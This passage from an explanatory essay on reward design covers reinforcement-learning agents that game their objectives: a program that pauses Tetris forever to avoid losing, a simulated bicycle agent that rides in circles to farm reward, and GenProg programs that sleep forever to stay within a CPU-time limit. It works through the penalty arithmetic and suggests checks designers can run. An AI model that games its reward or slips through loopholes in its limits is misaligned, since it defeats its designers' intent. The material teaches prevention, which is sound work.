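Murphy doesn't analyse the scores behind this decision, but his account of another game, Bubble Bobble, suggests an explanation. He thinks pausing that game looked like modest progress because some memory values, such as the position in the music, kept rising. If the same happened in Tetris, pausing would have scored better than any sequence of moves that ended the game.

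In Bubble Bobble, the program also used a pause productively. On its last life, it paused for about 1,000 frames, or 17 seconds, until the search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. A ban on pausing would have prevented this as well as the evasion in Tetris. Murphy was reluctant to ban the button and suggested letting the program skip a turn of its search instead, but he left this for future work.

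A reinforcement learning agent can have a similar reason to stall, because discounting shrinks later penalties. If the agent can pause forever, it avoids the penalty entirely. Raising the penalty gives it more reason to pause.

A per-step penalty doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pausing to avoid a loss. At 0.1 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for pausing forever is 10 points. An agent that is certain to lose will therefore lose at once if the penalty for losing is below 10, and pause if it is above 10. The same threshold determines whether a robot will crash to save time, so a penalty large enough to prevent deliberate crashes can also encourage an agent to stall when it has no good moves left.

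Whether stalling is a fault depends on whether it removes the danger. A car that parks in fog has avoided a collision, whereas a paused Tetris game is still one piece away from being lost. If the designer wants the game finished, they can treat a game still paused at the time limit as a loss and apply the full penalty without discounting. They can also stop the clock during a pause, so that the agent can't get closer to the end of the episode by waiting.

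### Riding in circles

In the last mechanism, the designer penalizes too few behaviors, so the agent can avoid penalties without exploiting a simulator fault or ending or delaying an episode. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. This agent, the one from Klassen's lecture, rode in circles because there was no penalty for riding away from the goal.

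Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius takes the bicycle about 100 metres closer and then about 100 metres further away, so it earns about 100 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away and reaching it ends the episode, riding straight there earns 1,000 points from this reward. Circling earns about as much after 10 laps and more after that.

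The reward alone may not explain the circling, because a direct ride to the goal earns about three times as many points per metre, and an agent that discounts later rewards heavily should prefer it. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to steer reliably can collect points by circling without ever finding the goal, so it has less reason to change its behaviour.

The fix is to penalise moving away at the same rate, as potential-based shaping does. A penalty of half a point per metre would be too small, because the agent would still gain about 50 points per lap.

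Lehman and colleagues report a similar gap in a limit on computing time. To stop GenProg from producing programs that ran for too long, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Some of the evolved programs then stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which used no processor time. A second limit on total elapsed time would close this gap.

A designer can look for some of these gaps before training. For rewards meant only to guide the agent, the designer can add up the points for a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started. If the total is positive, the agent can earn points by repeating the sequence. For cost signals, the designer can list the ways the agent could do nothing, such as pausing, sleeping or standing inside a hazard, and add up the penalty for each over a whole episode.
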